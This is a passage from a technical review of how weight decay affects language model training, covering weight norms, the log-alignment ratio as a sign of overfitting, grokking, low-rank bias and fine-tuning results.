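With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the equilibrium RMS of the weights is 0.071 and they turn 0.19° per step. The best settings on repeated text give much smaller weights that turn much faster than these. Across the four models, the RMS varies more than threefold, while the turn stays near 1° per step. This suggests that the search mostly selected for turning speed, although four models tuned on a coarse grid are weak evidence.

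Fast turning of the weights could prevent memorisation by adding noise, which blurs the fine adjustments needed to reproduce a particular text, and by making the weights depend mainly on the last few hundred steps. If so, a fixed norm with a high learning rate should regularise just as well as strong weight decay. Liu and colleagues matched effective learning rates across different norms, and rerunning their experiment on repeated text would settle this.

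Even in this setting, more weight decay is not always better. Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. As they added models, the best ensembles had members trained with less decay and more passes over the data than the best single model, because averaging cancels part of what each member memorises.

### Signs of overfitting in the weights

If norms reliably indicated generalisation, they should show when a model begins to overfit. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, tested several measures on three-billion-parameter models. They trained each for 2 billion tokens drawn from data sets of 200 million to 100 billion tokens, so the smaller sets were repeated up to about ten times. Models overfitted on two of the five data sets with Adam and on three with Muon.

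The main one was the log-alignment ratio, which Katie Everett and colleagues introduced in 2024 while studying how learning rates should change with model size. Shehper and Vaswani reused it as a sign of overfitting. For the output matrix W with n columns, it is

LAR = logₙ [ RMS(WX) / (RMS(W) · RMS(X)) ]

where X holds a batch of inputs. It measures how much a matrix amplifies its actual inputs for its size. The two 2-by-2 matrices from the first section give the extremes of normal behaviour. For the input (1, 1), the matrix with 2.5 in every entry outputs (5, 5), so the ratio in brackets is 5/2.5 = 2 and the LAR is 1, its maximum. The diagonal matrix outputs (3, −4), with an RMS of 3.54, which gives a LAR of 0.5, the value expected when weights and inputs are unrelated. Doubling W changes nothing, because its RMS appears in the denominator.

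On the largest data set, the LAR rose from about 0.5 to a peak of 0.68 to 0.69 and then declined slowly. It fell much faster in overfitting runs. Between steps 3,000 and 4,000, it fell by 0.026 in the Muon run on 200 million tokens, compared with 0.003 on the largest data set. The distance between the two curves closely followed the generalisation gap.

Measures of the weights alone did worse at signalling overfitting. The stable rank of the output matrix stayed between 15 and 20 in every run, although some norm-based bounds predict better generalisation when it is lower. The effective rank, which counts roughly how many singular values matter, distinguished the overfitting runs from the others under Muon but only slightly under Adam. With Adam, the early sign of overfitting appeared only in the activations. The share of the output matrix's squared norm in its strongest direction grew whether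 or not the model overfitted. The evidence is correlational, and Shehper and Vaswani did not test whether keeping the LAR high would prevent overfitting.

### Grokking

Weight decay plays a more visible role in grokking, where a small network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Varma and colleagues explained this in 2023 as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The generalising circuit can produce the same scores with smaller weights, so decay gradually favours it. This is the strongest form of the classical argument for small norms.

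Shehper and Vaswani trained two-layer transformers on twelve such tasks, including addition modulo 97, with λ = 1. Eight grokked within 50,000 passes over the data and four did not, so strong decay alone does not guarantee grokking. In the models that grokked, the LAR of the output matrix ended above 0.65. By their formula for the number of directions the output layer uses, n^(2(1−LAR)), a layer of width 128 uses about 30 directions at an LAR of 0.65 and about 15 at 0.72. Because λ was the same in every run, the study links generalisation to how concentrated the weights are but does not isolate the effect of their norm.

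Little of this carries over to ordinary pretraining. Addition modulo 97 has only 9,409 questions, and half were in the training set, so the network could memorise that half and then train for thousands of passes with weight decay. A language model that reads each text once never reaches the memorising stage. The closest parallel is long training on repeated text. In a few of their longest diffusion runs, Ni and colleagues saw the validation loss rise and then fall a second time.

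### Whether the best-tuned models share a norm

If smaller norms improved the loss on fresh text, the best-tuned models should have the smallest norms. Filatov and colleagues measured norms in more than two thousand runs, mostly with a 69-million-parameter model and the Scion optimiser, without weight decay. They varied the learning rate and batch size for training lengths from 2 billion to 138 billion tokens. The norm they recorded was the length of the output matrix's longest row times the square root of the matrix's width. Because their model normalises the input to this layer, that norm is also the highest score the layer could give any token.

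At every training length, the settings with the lowest loss ended with a norm of about 128. The best norm was about 170 in a comparison of models up to 12 times as wide and 32 times as deep. Smaller and larger norms were associated with higher loss. Many pairs of learning rate and batch size reached a norm of 128, but only one of them gave the lowest loss.

The best value also depends on the setup. It was about 2,000 for Adam with momentum, and about 8 when Filatov and colleagues removed most of the normalisation layers, including the one before the output matrix. When the learning rate declined at the end of a run, norms that differed by a factor of four to eight gave the same loss. Filatov and colleagues suspect that lower norms may have advantages, but leave the question open.

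No run varied the norm alone. The learning rate and batch size set both the norm and the loss, so the shared value may be a by-product of good tuning. It could also reflect how confident the model has to be, because the output matrix sets the scale of the scores. In a separate test with λ = 0.1, weight decay held the norm near its ceiling of 1/λ = 10, far below 128. A decay that suits the hidden matrices may therefore be too strong for the output matrix.

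### Decay and low-rank weights

Decay may favour simpler functions through the rank of the weights, even where their size is irrelevant. A low-rank matrix responds to only a few directions of its input. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, show how an ℓ2 penalty produces such matrices. When gradient descent with the penalty stops moving, the pull of decay exactly cancels the gradient, so

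λW = −(gradient of the loss)

In a network without activation functions and with a single output, the gradient of each hidden matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which has rank one. The matrix must therefore have rank one too. A weaker result holds for networks with activation functions, where a larger λ forces the average stable rank down. Both results hold whether or not the network predicts well, so low rank is not itself a sign of good generalisation.

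Pretraining violates most of the assumptions. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori found low stable ranks in public models such as Phi-2 and GPT-J, but there are no versions of these models trained without weight decay to compare them with. They varied λ only in a network with two hidden layers of ten units.

Han and colleagues provide a better test by varying λ in one-billion-parameter models and tracking the rank of the product of the query and key matrices, which determines the attention scores. Penalising the squared norms of two matrices amounts to penalising the sum of their product's singular values, so small singular values are pulled down as strongly as large ones and can reach zero. The rank fell as λ rose, and λ = 1 roughly halved it. But at the usual λ of 0.1 the product was close to full rank, so low rank can't explain the benefits of ordinary decay. In their Llama-2 models, the product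 of the value and output matrices kept its rank up to λ = 1, but at higher λ its rank collapsed, together with performance.

### Scores on other tasks

The strongest evidence that decay improves generalisation on fresh text comes from fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model is trained further on a specific task. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their models on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. On the reasoning tasks, λ = 1 was best after pretraining on 20 tokens per parameter, and λ = 0.3 after 140.

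Models with higher validation loss sometimes did better after fine-tuning. In the longer runs, validation loss was 2.609 at λ = 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1, but the two models with more decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The gap of about 0.1 between the lowest and highest loss is large for an optimiser comparison, so pretraining loss can be a poor guide for a developer who plans to train the model further.

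The smaller norm could cause this benefit by acting as a higher learning rate in fine-tuning. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 shrinks the equilibrium norm about 3.2-fold, so the same fine-tuning learning rate turns the weights about 3.2 times as far per step. But Han and colleagues varied the fine-tuning learning rate, batch size and decay, and models with more pretraining decay still did better, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

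They suggest instead that decay organises what the model has learned. They trained linear classifiers on the model's internal vectors to recognise the topic of a news article or the sentiment of a film review. The classifiers were generally more accurate on models with more decay, at every layer. Higher classifier accuracy was also associated with better results after fine-tuning, but none of their experiments changed the internal vectors while holding decay fixed.

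Jiang and colleagues' spectral clipping and Owen and colleagues' weight rescaling also raised benchmark scores without fine-tuning, by up to about two points, but neither experiment matched the effective learning rate. The fine-tuning results have the same weakness, because λ affected both the size of the weights and how fast their direction changed throughout pretraining.
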